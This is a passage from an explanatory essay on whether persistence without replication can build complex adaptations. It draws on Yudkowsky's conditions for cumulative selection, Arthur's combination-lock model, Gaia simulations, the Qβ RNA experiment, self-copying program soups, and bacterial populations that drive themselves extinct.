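Inferring the amount of selection from the finished organism is also risky. A natural method is to count the DNA sites where a change would do harm and allow two bits for each, since DNA has four possible letters. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show that this method can greatly overstate the amount of selection. In a standard model where the effect of each site depends on all the others, a random genome of five million sites improves through only about 17 mutations before it reaches a point where any single further change would make it worse. Counting sites would attribute ten million bits to selection, although nearly the whole sequence is still random.

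### Stars and corporations

Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, predicted that natural selection would continue as long as there were limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that the real question was how much selection there would be. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be there when someone looks at the sky, so the visible stars are a selected group. But a long-lived star does not pass its longevity on to other stars, so astronomers should not expect to find complicated structures that look designed to keep a star burning.

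Companies are a harder case, since they compete, go bankrupt and sometimes produce spin-offs. Yudkowsky objects that the spin-offs do not resemble their parents closely enough. If a company's great-great-grandchildren are hardly like it, selection can build on itself for about four generations before the earlier results are lost.

He contrasts this with DNA, which cells copy with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. On his figures, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread. That matches a standard approximation, 2 ln(N)/s, where s is the advantage and N is the population size, here 100,000. At his error rate, a gene of a thousand bases has less than a 1 per cent chance of acquiring an error along one line of descent in that time. So it will still be there, nearly always intact, when another gene that depends on it appears.

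Yudkowsky thinks that most of the complexity in a company comes from the people who design it, and that going bankrupt or not adds only a handful of bits. The limit on filters supports him on the second point. A company that has come through five crises, each of which destroyed half of its competitors, has passed a filter worth at most five bits. His conditions for enough cumulative selection to produce complex adaptations are:

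- things that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the characteristics and reproduction
- accurate inheritance of the characteristics over many generations
- frequent births that replace a large part of the breeding population
- all of this continuing through many rounds

These conditions are why he was not very worried about evolution among artificial self-copying machines. Their makers could encrypt the instructions so that any copying error would scramble them completely, leaving almost no heritable variation to select. He presents the conditions as jointly sufficient, but his argument does not show that each is necessary.

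Several readers thought he had chosen the wrong unit. One pointed out that a company's successful idea can spread to other companies without anything like biological reproduction. Another cited the economist Eric Beinhocker, who treats business plans as what competes and gets copied. But the copying is often slow and inaccurate. A third reader recalled how few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control decades after W. Edwards Deming and others began promoting it. Treating ideas or practices as the unit weakens the argument from spin-offs, but anyone who believes in corporate evolution then has to show that companies copy practices accurately.

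In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that even if managers chose their policies at random, the surviving firms would be those that happened to make a profit, so an observer might wrongly credit the managers with foresight. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations have difficulty changing, and that much of the change in an industry comes from some organisations replacing others. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) uses Price's definition to distinguish subset selection, which only removes members, from generative selection, which also produces new ones.

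These arguments are theoretical, and the obvious evidence is ambiguous. Older firms often fail at lower rates than young ones, but that could be because firms learn or because the weak ones have already failed, as in Vaupel and Yashin's two groups. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow individual firms and check whether their practices change and whether other firms adopt the practices of successful ones.

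Another reader accepted the conditions but objected that selection can have important results without producing anything complicated. Suppose someone makes tiny machines that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit tells them to stop. If the circuit fails in one machine and its copies inherit the fault, they will keep multiplying after the others have stopped. A single round of selection would be enough for a disaster, and the faulty machines would be simpler than the originals. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which is about where complex adaptations come from, not how much damage a simple change can do.

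## Whether persistence without copying can build complicated things

The first of Yudkowsky's conditions for complex adaptations is that things replicate, but he did not show that this is necessary. Okasha and Godfrey-Smith think that selection achieves little without replication. Okasha observes that atoms differ in their chances of decaying, and buildings in their chances of being demolished, but that neither will develop adaptations as a result. Godfrey-Smith adds that if nothing multiplies, fitness can differ only if the collection shrinks, so selection cannot explain where anything new came from.

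Toman and Flegr's snowstorm example shows why sorting by persistence normally cannot build anything like an eye. The snowflakes that arrive late in a storm are no sturdier than the early ones, however many fragile flakes have melted in between. Suppose ten separate features each help a snowflake last, and one flake in a hundred has any given feature. Only one flake in 10²⁰ would have all ten. Under natural selection, a helpful feature spreads through the population, so the next helpful feature will probably arise in an individual that already has the first. Toman and Flegr conclude that persistence alone can account for characteristics that need one or two changes, but not for those that need a long series of changes.

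Persistence can also retain complicated things that natural selection built for another purpose. According to Toman and Flegr, sexual reproduction probably began as a way to repair damaged DNA. It also helped species cope with changing conditions, and lineages that lost it tended to die out. If so, persistence explains why sex is so common but not how it arose.

Doolittle pointed out in 2014 that survivors can change while they survive, so something that has lasted a long time has had more opportunities to acquire features that help it last. One of his examples is that bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which lets a community adjust quickly to new conditions. But these exchanges probably began because viruses and other pieces of DNA spread through them, in which case copying produced the feature before persistence favoured it. Bourrat's models from the same year go further, because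 durable things in them turn into replicators. However, Toman and Flegr take the models to show that one individual might need much longer than its expected lifetime to collect several improvements.

### What makes selection cumulative

Arthur states his conditions for cumulative selection without mentioning reproduction. He considers a system with features that can take different values, and calls the values at a given moment the system's state. A lock is a system, its wheels are features, and the letters now showing are its state. Selection is cumulative if three conditions hold:

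- **Variation:** the features change at random over time.
- **Differential persistence:** some states last longer than others before they change.
- **Memory:** the present state is about as persistent as the states just before it.

Changes that make the system more persistent last longer before other changes replace them. The system therefore spends most of its time in persistent states, and an observer will probably find it in one. Lewontin's conditions are a special case in which the system is a whole population and inheritance supplies the memory.

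A sieve does not meet the conditions because it generates no new variants. When a mixture of beads is poured through a series of meshes, each finer than the one above, the beads that get through are smaller at every level. This can look like steady improvement, but every bead that reaches the bottom was in the mixture at the start. Quartz sand forms in much the same way. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica break down and its quartz remains, so a beach can consist almost entirely of a mineral that was only part of the original rock. Blind guessing generates plenty of variants, but it does not meet the conditions either, because no guess builds on earlier ones.

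Pando, the aspen grove, does seem to qualify. Its stems last longer in some places than in others, because the soil is better or fewer animals browse there. A new stem comes up within 30 or 40 metres of an existing one, a short distance in so large a grove. A good patch can therefore fill up over time, as long-lived stems send up others nearby. If new stems could appear anywhere in the grove, stems lost from a good patch would be replaced only by chance. Arthur concedes to one critic, the philosopher François Papale, that ordinary natural selection could also explain this, because stems produce other stems.

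### A lock with 23 wheels

Arthur adapts an example from Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander to show how much difference accumulation makes. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each with the 26 letters of the alphabet, and the target is Hamlet's line "Methinks it is like a weasel" without the spaces. Dawkins's version bred a population of phrases, but Arthur's has a single lock and nothing reproduces.

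| Method | Average number of tries | Time at one try a second |
|---|---|---|
| Spin every wheel each time | 26²³, or about 3.5 × 10³² | about 10²⁵ years |
| Fix the correct letters in order, from the left | 576 | just under 10 minutes |
| Fix the correct letters in any order | about 96 | about a minute and a half |

With blind guessing, all 23 letters have to come up at once, so every extra wheel multiplies the work by 26. If the letters have to be fixed in order, the first takes 26 tries on average. Each later letter takes 25, because one time in 26 it comes up on the same try as the letter before it, and 26 + 22 × 25 = 576. If the order does not matter, all the wheels search at the same time and the slowest one determines how long the search takes. The average is then approximately

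26 × (ln 23 + 0.577) ≈ 96 tries.

Doubling the number of wheels would add only about 18 tries to this, whereas it would square the number that blind guessing needs.

Whether the intermediate stages can survive determines which of the two faster methods is more realistic. Arthur illustrates this with the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed, four changes are enough. If every stage has to be an English word, one route takes five: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Some pairs of words have no route between them. A living thing has to stay alive at every stage, so some useful arrangements may be out of reach even for cumulative selection.

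The search also slows down if the lock sometimes loses correct letters. If each correct letter has a 1 per cent chance of being spun again at every try, Arthur's equations imply that each wheel will be correct about 80 per cent of the time in the long run, and the whole phrase will show on about one try in 170. If the chance is 10 per cent, each wheel will be correct only 29 per cent of the time, and the phrase will show on about one try in three trillion, or one second in 100,000 years.

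Arthur defines a complex adaptation as one that a random search would take an extremely long time to find. By that definition, a row of 23 As is as complex as the line from *Hamlet*, since it is equally hard to reach by guessing. So the lock shows that cumulative selection can find very improbable things, but these need not have many parts that work together. Selection can even favour fewer parts, as when cave fish lose their eyes.

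The model also assumes that matching the target makes a letter last. The lock's rules stop a wheel when it shows the correct letter, while the others keep spinning. Arthur argues that the target stands for whatever happens to be most persistent, so nothing needs to know the phrase in advance. This answers the objection that the model covertly assumes a purpose, but it doesn't explain why being persistent should protect the particular letters responsible for it.

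An invented lock shows how persistence without copying can fail to build something complicated. Occasional jolts each spin one wheel chosen at random, and they come less often when more letters are correct. This lock seems to meet all three of Arthur's conditions: its letters vary, some combinations last longer than others, and each combination is nearly the same as the one before it. But a jolt is just as likely to spin a given correct wheel as a given wrong one. Correct letters therefore slow the lock's random wandering without directing it towards the phrase, which it would still need something like 26²³ jolts to reach.

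Useful cumulative selection therefore seems to require that the features that make a whole last are less likely to change than its other features. It is not enough for the whole to last longer in some states than in others. Pando meets this requirement, since a stem in good soil is itself more likely to survive. But Pando's stems also multiply, and so do the organisms in nearly all of Arthur's other examples. The exceptions are the lock and artificial neural networks, and in both a person designed the rule that retains what works.

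### One planet with no offspring

Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, that life helps to keep the earth habitable, is a good test of whether persistence can build complicated things without reproduction. Arthur and Wilkinson recount how evolutionary biologists, including Doolittle in 1981 and Dawkins in 1982, objected that the hypothesis made the planet sound like an organism with a purpose. Natural selection could not have given the earth a purpose, since there is only one earth and it has no offspring to inherit its traits.

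Lovelock's best-known reply was Daisyworld, a model planet with black and white daisies that he published with Andrew Watson in 1983. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white ones reflect it and cool them. When the planet is cold, the black daisies spread and warm it, and when it is hot, the white ones spread and cool it. This keeps the temperature near the level that suits them both, even though regulating it is not a goal of any daisy.

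In *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, Lenton, Daines and colleagues call Daisyworld a special case because the traits that help a daisy also happen to stabilise the planet. The model does not explain why living things would have traits that do both. On Earth, a microbe's waste gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and may change the climate long after the microbe has died, so natural selection does little to favour microbes with helpful waste.

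The earth may simply have been lucky, since one of so many planets was bound to turn out well. Arthur argues that large numbers help much less than people expect. If a trillion planets each made one blind guess at the lock, they could expect to match a phrase of only about eight letters. But nobody knows how long the phrase for the earth's climate would be, or how many other phrases would have done as well, so this argument weakens the appeal to luck without ruling it out.

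Lenton and colleagues favour a process called sequential selection, in which a single planet goes through one arrangement of life and environment after another. Life begins, and new kinds of organism change the environment. If they make it much worse, most life dies, as it might when ice covers nearly the whole planet and only a few warm refuges remain. The survivors spread again, and their descendants change the environment in some other way. This continues until life reaches, by chance, a stable arrangement, which then persists.

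The idea goes back to a machine that the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s out of four bomb-navigation devices from the Second World War. The machine had to keep four quantities within set limits. Whenever one strayed outside them, the machine rewired itself at random until it found wiring that kept all four in range, a search that took longer with more units.

Lenton and colleagues describe sequential selection as "satisficing rather than optimising", meaning that it stops at the first arrangement that is good enough and cannot refine it. In the lock analogy, the planet spins all the wheels at once until an acceptable combination comes up. This can work well if a large share of combinations are acceptable, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. Arthur therefore does not count sequential selection as cumulative. He thinks it could become cumulative if enough survives each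 collapse (such as species in refuges, seeds in the soil or working nutrient cycles) for the next attempt to start from what the last one achieved.

Boyle and colleagues raise a further difficulty. The planet gets another attempt only if some life survived the last collapse, so sequential selection assumes some of the durability that the Gaia hypothesis was meant to explain.

### Ten thousand model biospheres

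Doolittle's alternative, selection by survival, needs no collapses. A planet's life changes as it goes along, and planets that happen to acquire stabilising features last longer and have time to acquire more. Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative Mechanisms for Gaia*, tested the idea in a computer model. Each model planet is a flask of microbes that consume some of four nutrients and excrete others, warming or cooling the flask as a side effect. The microbes reproduce and mutate, so the mixture of species changes and the temperature changes with it. At every time step, all the life in the flask has a small chance of dying out at once:

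chance of extinction = 0.000002 + 0.000002 × distance from the ideal temperature.

Every planet began at a temperature of 0, in arbitrary units, and the ideal was 100, 300 or 500. Nicholson and colleagues ran 10,000 planets under each of three assumptions:

- **Pure chance:** life has no effect on the temperature, so the risk of extinction never changes.
- **Survival alone:** microbes change the temperature, and this alters the planet's risk of extinction but not how fast the microbes grow.
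- **Feedback:** the temperature also affects the microbes, which grow fastest at the ideal.

When the ideal was 500, the planets started in poor conditions, with a risk of dying out of about one in a thousand per step. At that rate, about one planet in 10,000 would survive roughly 9,200 steps by pure chance. Planets in the survival-alone group died out at much the same rate at first, but a significant number lived far longer than any planet in the pure-chance group.

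When the ideal temperature was 100, the result was reversed, and planets whose microbes changed the temperature did worse on average than planets where life had no effect. In the survival-alone group, the temperature drifts as species come and go. From a bad starting point, many possible paths lead somewhere better, but from a starting point close to the ideal, most lead away from it. In one run with an ideal of 300, the temperature settled at around −1,000, which made extinction more than four times as likely as at the start.

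The surviving planets looked better regulated as time went on. Their average distance from the ideal rose at first, as many planets made their own conditions worse, and then fell as those planets died out, much as the average risk did in Vaupel and Yashin's two groups. The drift did not favour the ideal, just as the jolts to the invented lock did not favour correct letters. Selection by survival in this model filters random histories. It has more states to select from than a filter applied to rocks, because the histories keep producing new ones, but it does not direct the histories.

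Feedback does direct them to some extent, because microbes that push the temperature too far from the ideal grow more slowly and so push it less. This stopped planets from reaching the worst temperatures, but it also trapped some of them near the limit of what their microbes could bear. With the ideal at 500, feedback shortened the planets' lives, and sufficiently sensitive microbes starved almost immediately. With the ideal at 300, a few planets with mild feedback outlasted every planet in the survival-alone group. With it at 100, feedback did better than survival alone but generally worse than pure chance.

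Nicholson and colleagues conclude that selection by survival can help a biosphere last, which is true when it starts in poor conditions. They also stress that a "guided random walk" is important for life to persist over very long periods. The model is an easy test in one respect, because only one quantity, the planet's temperature, had to reach a good value. A good climate that depended on many quantities would be much harder to reach by drifting.

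### When one nutrient cycle displaces another

Competition between parts of a single planet might do better, because the planet could then lose a bad arrangement without losing all its life. Boyle and colleagues simulated this with their short and long nutrient loops. Each of the four species in the model has one genetic type that performs its reaction and another that does not. Mutations destroy this ability more often than they create it. The researchers averaged 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

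When the short loop eliminated the long one, it did so by changing the climate, since natural selection within the species never favoured the short loop's reactions over the long loop's. The outcome depended heavily on how fast the climate changed relative to the microbes. In two otherwise identical simulations, the short loop took over when the climate ran ten times slower than the biology, but when it ran twenty times slower, the climate never reached the point of sudden change and both loops survived.

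The short loop's win did not benefit life in general, because less of the essential nutrient remained in the system once the long loop disappeared. Boyle and colleagues compare this to a tragedy of the commons. Recycling was highest when neither loop could affect the climate and ordinary natural selection strongly favoured all four reactions. Even when persistence selection works, it favours the cycle that outlasts its rival, which may not be the one that keeps the planet most habitable.

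In a separate model, Boyle and colleagues estimated how often this sort of displacement might happen. For it to happen, organisms have to affect their surroundings in a way that also sustains them. This arrangement has to survive natural selection among the organisms, which may undermine it, and last long enough to affect the whole planet. The effect on the planet then has to favour this arrangement over others, most likely by killing its competitors. Their best guess is that all of this happens about one time in twenty. The figure depends on assumptions, such as population size, that would be very hard to check for the ancient earth, so it is better evidence that the process is possible than of how common it was.

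Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their model prevents natural selection from favouring traits that destabilise the planet. It will often do so, because it acts on organisms now, regardless of what their waste will do to the climate in a million years. Boyle and colleagues also deny that persistence selection resembles the step-by-step construction of complex adaptations. The complicated parts of their system, the microbes and their chemical reactions, are there because organisms reproduce.

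Arthur and Wilkinson object instead to Doolittle's attempt to make Gaia respectable by showing that it counts as Darwinian. They accept that persistence matters and list the simulation by Boyle and colleagues among the active research on it. But they argue that a theory of the planet only has to be consistent with natural selection, whereas Doolittle wants natural selection to explain it. They compare this to expecting particle physics to explain a peacock's tail. They also complain that his version largely neglects the physical environment and relies on verbal arguments while ignoring decades of computer models, including the flask model that Nicholson and colleagues used.

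The complaint about models seems more serious than the question of whether to call a process Darwinian, which is largely a matter of words. Verbal arguments can easily miss results like the one in which living things that altered their planet made it less likely to survive. Thomas and colleagues are sympathetic to thinking in terms of persistence, but they would not apply their own framework to the biosphere, because there are no other biospheres to compare it with. They also say that the effects of persistence without growth or reproduction at any level tend to be temporary or fail to accumulate.

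### Molecules with unequal lifetimes

Before life began, there were no organisms to supply complicated parts, so persistence would have had to produce them without copying. The evidence in *How Information Evolves* that long-lived molecules become the most common building material comes from simulations of stability-driven assembly. In this process, simple units join at random to form larger ones, each kind of unit has its own lifetime, and new simple units keep arriving.

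The simplest version uses strings of the letters A, B and C. ABCABA lasts 100 generations, ABA and ABC last 50, AB and BC last 30, and everything else lasts one. Each generation, five new single letters appear and strings join at random 100 times. In a control, every string lasts one generation.

The variety of the mixture in the control stayed at about six bits, equivalent to 64 equally common kinds. Unequal lifetimes reduced it to about four bits, equivalent to 16. It fell to about three bits in a version where strings could also exchange parts instead of only joining end to end. The two sets of simulations differed only in the lifetimes, so the lifetimes must have caused the skew.

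A more chemical version started with small molecules such as methane and benzene and ran for 1,000 generations. The number of different compounds rose above 200 and then fell to about 50. One compound made up about 54 per cent of the final mixture, and the four most common made up more than 85 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the compounds were of kinds absent at the start, so the process did more than filter the starting molecules.

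But the lifetimes were built into both versions rather than derived from chemistry. In the string version, the set-up specified which strings were long-lived, so it is no surprise that they became common. In the chemical version, a rule of thumb added 0.8 of a generation to a molecule's lifetime for every atom other than hydrogen, except in the largest molecules. Under that rule, methane lasts about six generations, and the compound that came to dominate, which has 18 such atoms, lasts about 18 generations. Larger molecules therefore had an advantage from the start. The chemical version also left out solvents and real reaction speeds, and some of its steps would take several stages in a laboratory.

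Adler (2026), in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, draws a more cautious conclusion. The comparison with equal lifetimes shows that differences in persistence can produce selection without a programmer to say which strings are best, but it does not by itself show open-ended evolution, in which new kinds of structure keep appearing indefinitely. A mixture becomes more orderly when a few compounds crowd out the rest, but none of those compounds needs to be an adaptation in the way an eye is.

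There is also some doubt about whether these simulations avoid copying. Units leave the mixture only when their lifetimes run out, so when two units combine, both remain and the product contains a duplicate of a piece from each. In a real reaction, the original two would be used up. In the version where strings exchange parts, AB from one ABC can join C from another to make a third ABC while the first two are still there. This is effectively copying, and it favours whatever is already common. A fairer test of persistence alone would remove units from the mixture when they react.

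## What changes when things are copied

Snowflakes land at the same rate however many are already on the ground, but a new bacterium can come only from an existing one. Copying therefore changes the arithmetic of persistence. The number of snowflakes settles at the rate of arrival times the average lifetime, whereas for replicators

change in number per day = (copies each one makes per day − chance of loss per day) × number present.

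The kind whose rate of copying most exceeds its rate of loss increases fastest. A long life helps because it lowers the chance of loss, but frequent copying can more than make up for a short one.

### Static and dynamic stability

Toman and Flegr call a thing statically stable if it is unlikely to perish or turn into something else. The dynamic stability of a kind of thing depends on how much faster its copies appear than disappear. A boulder can have only static stability, while a strain of bacteria can have high dynamic stability even if each cell lasts less than an hour before dividing.

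The chemist Addy Pross drew a similar distinction earlier. In his version, static stability is thermodynamic, like that of a substance with no tendency to react further, while "dynamic kinetic stability" describes a population that lasts by constantly replacing its members. Pross treats these as separate kinds, but Toman and Flegr regard the dynamic kind as a special case of the static kind, in which the information about how to make copies is what lasts. They think the disagreement is mainly conceptual, but their version makes it clearer what persists. A gene's sequence can survive for millions of years, although no molecule that carries it lasts nearly so long.

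A short-lived thing can come to outnumber a longer-lived one if it copies itself fast enough. In an invented example, a durable molecule lasts 100 days on average and makes a copy every 50 days, while a fragile one lasts two days on average and makes 0.6 copies a day. The durable molecule makes an average of two copies over its life and the fragile one only 1.2. But the fragile molecule's copies are made much earlier and can then be copied themselves, so its kind grows by about 10 per cent a day, against 1 per cent for the durable kind. Starting with one fragile molecule and 1,000 durable ones, the expected numbers of the two kinds would be equal after about 77 days.

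That assumes there is plenty of room. If crowding destroys both kinds at the same extra rate, the fragile kind still wins, because the gap between its copying and loss rates shrinks by the same amount as the durable kind's and so remains larger. But crowding may slow copying instead, perhaps because raw materials run short. If it halves the rate of copying, each durable molecule makes 0.01 copies a day and has a 0.01 chance of being lost, so its kind holds steady. Each fragile molecule makes 0.3 copies a day and has a 0.5 chance of being lost, so its kind dies out. In both cases the kind with the larger gap wins, but one has to measure the gap under the conditions in which the kinds compete.

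### RNA in a test tube

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, tested what would happen to a replicator that only had to multiply as fast as possible. They used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and an enzyme called a replicase copies it.

The researchers mixed purified replicase, the building blocks of RNA and some viral RNA, and kept the mixture at 35°C for 20 minutes. They then moved 0.02 of the 0.25 millilitres into a new tube containing fresh enzyme and building blocks but no RNA. They did this 74 times, cutting the waiting time in stages to five minutes so that the molecules that finished copying first would keep their advantage.

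Static stability did almost nothing to help molecules persist in this experiment. The first tube contained about 100 billion molecules of RNA, and each transfer kept only 8 per cent of the mixture. After ten transfers, about one of the original molecules would have been left, however tough they were. Any particular molecule had about a one in 10⁸¹ chance of remaining after 74 transfers.

The RNA could no longer produce infectious virus after the fourth transfer. By the end it had lost 83 per cent of its length and was producing new molecules 15 times as fast as the original. This was partly because a molecule with 17 per cent of the original length should take about a sixth of the time to copy, and partly because the enzyme was joining building blocks 2.6 times as fast. Mills and colleagues inferred that the new molecule worked better with the enzyme. The new molecule was also not a random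 fragment of the original, since random fragments cannot complete the copying process.

The virus needs its other genes to make a protective coat and to produce the replicase in an infected cell. In the tube there were no cells to infect and the researchers supplied the enzyme, so those genes only slowed copying. The successful molecule was therefore much simpler than its ancestor and could not have replicated outside the laboratory. Copying lets selection simplify things as well as build complicated ones. Toman and Flegr expect such simplification in a simple and stable environment, where replicators compete only on the speed and accuracy of copying. They think that more elaborate adaptations arise because real environments change and contain other evolving organisms.

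### Programs that copied themselves

Mills and colleagues started with a replicator and deliberately favoured the fastest copies. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs, each a string of 64 bytes, and did not deliberately favour any of them. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as "copy a byte from here to there", and nearly all the others did nothing. In each round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one string, ran it for a limited time and cut it in half again. A running program could rewrite both itself and its partner. The programs had no task or score, and their number never changed.

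Self-copying programs took over this "soup" within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected this by compressing the memory, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than a random one. Self-copiers also took over in about half of 1,000 runs without the occasional random changes to the bytes, where the programs changed only by running.

A self-copier can easily fail despite the advantage that copying gives it. When the researchers added one hand-written self-copier to a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. In half of its encounters its partner's code runs first and may destroy it, so it can be wiped out before there are many copies.

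Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because the programs interacted and modified themselves. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, revised that conclusion. The team had developed a test that could recognise a single self-copier, so they no longer had to wait for self-copiers to take over. They used it to compare the soup with blind guessing.

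| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random strings, every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, about half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can make a program read and write at matching positions in the two halves of the string. Guessing with a well-chosen mixture of bytes therefore found self-copiers faster than the soup did. Even the worst method needed only about 25 bits of luck, in the measure used earlier for filters, which is well within a computer's reach.

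But blind search could never fill the soup with self-copiers, because it does not copy the programs it finds. Knierim and colleagues also ran soups in which they blocked programs from combining pieces that earlier programs had copied. Self-copiers still appeared, but did not take over. Together, the experiments suggest that blind search can easily account for the first self-copier in this system, while interaction between programs accounts for its spread.

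Whether self-copiers arise depends heavily on the design of the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long. None arose, even after billions of program runs, and none arose in a variant that allowed a 25-byte self-copier. When the researchers put one in by hand, self-copiers often took over quickly. So a replicator that could outcompete everything else may still never arise because it is too hard to find. The more successful language has a built-in instruction for copying a byte, much as Mills and colleagues supplied an enzyme. The researchers set the programs no goal, but they made copying easy by choosing that language.

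### Gaining a larger share of less

In the soup, one kind of program could become more common only by replacing others, because the total number of programs was fixed. But a living population can change in size, and a variant can increase its share of the population while making the whole population smaller.

The pseudonymous writer gwern made this the main objection to Grace's suggestion that natural selection made us for existence. In reply to Grace, gwern argued that selection depends on relative fitness, so it can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction, as long as their share of the group keeps growing. In gwern's view, Grace had revived group selectionism, the belief that traits generally evolve because they are good for the group, and had renamed the group's good "existence". As gwern correctly adds, the Price equation has no term that rewards total existence,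 since halving everyone's fitness doesn't change the result.

In his 2007 essay *Evolving to Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" that makes its bearer die to save the species. Suppose ten members of a species of 1,000 carry the gene, and one of them sacrifices itself to avert a disaster that would have killed the whole species. Nine carriers and 990 others survive. The gene's share falls from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, because the sacrifice saved carriers and non-carriers alike. After nine more disasters there are no carriers left, and the next disaster ends the species.

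A gene for self-sacrifice would spread more if its bearers mainly saved relatives, who are more likely than others to carry it. Inclusive genetic fitness can therefore explain some kinds of self-sacrifice, but not a gene that leads its bearers to save everyone equally.

Harm that falls on everyone equally has no effect on shares either. Suppose that a population contains cooperators, who contribute to some common good, and cheats, who benefit from it without contributing. If cheats make up a share q of the population, the average numbers of surviving offspring are

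cooperator: 1.2 − 0.4q
cheat: 1.3 − 0.4q.

A cheat gains 0.1 by not contributing, and everyone loses more as cheats become more common.

| Share of cheats | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per cheat | Average | Share of cheats in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 26.7% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 52.4% |
| 75% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 76.9% |
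| 100% | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |

The average is 1.2 − 0.3q, and the share of cheats rises in each generation by

0.1 × q × (1 − q) / (1.2 − 0.3q).

The damage that cheats do, 0.4q, cancels out of the numerator because it reduces how many offspring everyone has by the same amount. It affects the average number of offspring, and so the size of the population, but it cannot stop the cheats from spreading.

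If the population starts with 1,000 members, ten of them cheats, it grows to nearly four million in about 60 generations. By then two-thirds of its members are cheats, and it begins to shrink. Once nearly everyone is a cheat, each generation is 10 per cent smaller than the last. About 220 generations after the start, the expected number of survivors is below one. A cooperator that appeared in the last stages would not rescue the population, because it would have 0.8 offspring on average, while the cheats would have 0.9.

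Predicting whether a population will last therefore requires the actual numbers of offspring, which biologists call absolute fitness. The forum post *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* criticises biologists for taking relative fitness for granted. One reply points out that the original derivations of natural selection use absolute fitness, and that relative fitness is only a convenient restatement when population size is constant. In the example, relative fitness is enough to predict the cheats' takeover, but not the extinction that follows.

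Selection doesn't always produce what would make a population grow fastest, and the ratio of males to females is a real example. Yudkowsky compares two groups in which every mother has four children. In one group she has two sons and two daughters, and in the other one son and three daughters. The second group will have 50 per cent more grandchildren and 125 per cent more great-grandchildren, since one male can father the children of several females. But every child has one father and one mother. If there are ten females to every male, the average son has ten times as many children as the average daughter, so a gene for having sons will spread until the advantage disappears. This explains why many species have roughly equal numbers of each sex, even where the males do nothing for their young.

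So gwern's objection refutes the view that natural selection within a population generally promotes the population's survival. It doesn't rule out persistence selection among whole populations, which Grace's broad definition includes. Whether selection among populations can outweigh selection within them depends on the circumstances.

### Populations that destroy themselves

Cheats fairly similar to the invented ones occur in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, tens of thousands of its cells gather and build a structure called a fruiting body. A small minority become tough spores, while the others die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutant strains produce few spores alone but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024), laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that such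 cheats can spread rapidly, sometimes causing population crashes and even extinctions. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported such self-inflicted extinctions in 2003.

Populations of *Myxococcus* can also collapse without such cheats. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) took nine strains from widely separated places, each competent at making spores alone, and mixed them in every possible pair. In most mixtures, the strains harmed each other and the total number of spores fell, sometimes to the point of extinction. How a strain responded to being mixed affected its success more than how well it made spores alone.

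*Ecological suicide in microbes* (Ratzke, Denk and Gore, 2018) describes a simpler way for bacteria to destroy themselves. The researchers grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a liquid containing 1 per cent glucose. As the bacteria fed on the sugar, they released acids that lowered the liquid's pH from neutral to about 4, roughly as acidic as tomato juice. The bacteria cannot survive at that pH, and the researchers found no living cells after 24 hours.

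Adding enough buffer, a chemical that resists changes in acidity, kept the population alive, which is good evidence that acid had been killing the bacteria. Giving them less sugar also saved them. So did moderate doses of salt, alcohol or an antibiotic, because these slowed growth and left too few bacteria to make the liquid deadly. At an intermediate level of buffer, a culture that began with many cells died out, while one that began with few survived.

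This may be fairly common. Ratzke and colleagues started with 119 strains of soil bacteria and tested the 22 that changed the acidity of their surroundings most. About a quarter of those 22 died out with little buffer but grew with more. The proportion among soil bacteria in general is probably much lower, because the 22 were chosen for being likely to show the effect.

The experiment shows that a population can wipe itself out by growing, but it does not show that natural selection caused this. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that a cell that uses glucose quickly gains an advantage over more restrained neighbours, while all of them share the harm from the acid. They did not test this by competing fast and slow users of glucose against each other. Natural selection does not inevitably lead to self-destruction, even in bacteria. In several species of another bacterium, *Burkholderia*, which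 they also mention, normal cells sense how many others are nearby and change their metabolism before the conditions become deadly. Mutants that lack this sense die out.

### When larger groups can win

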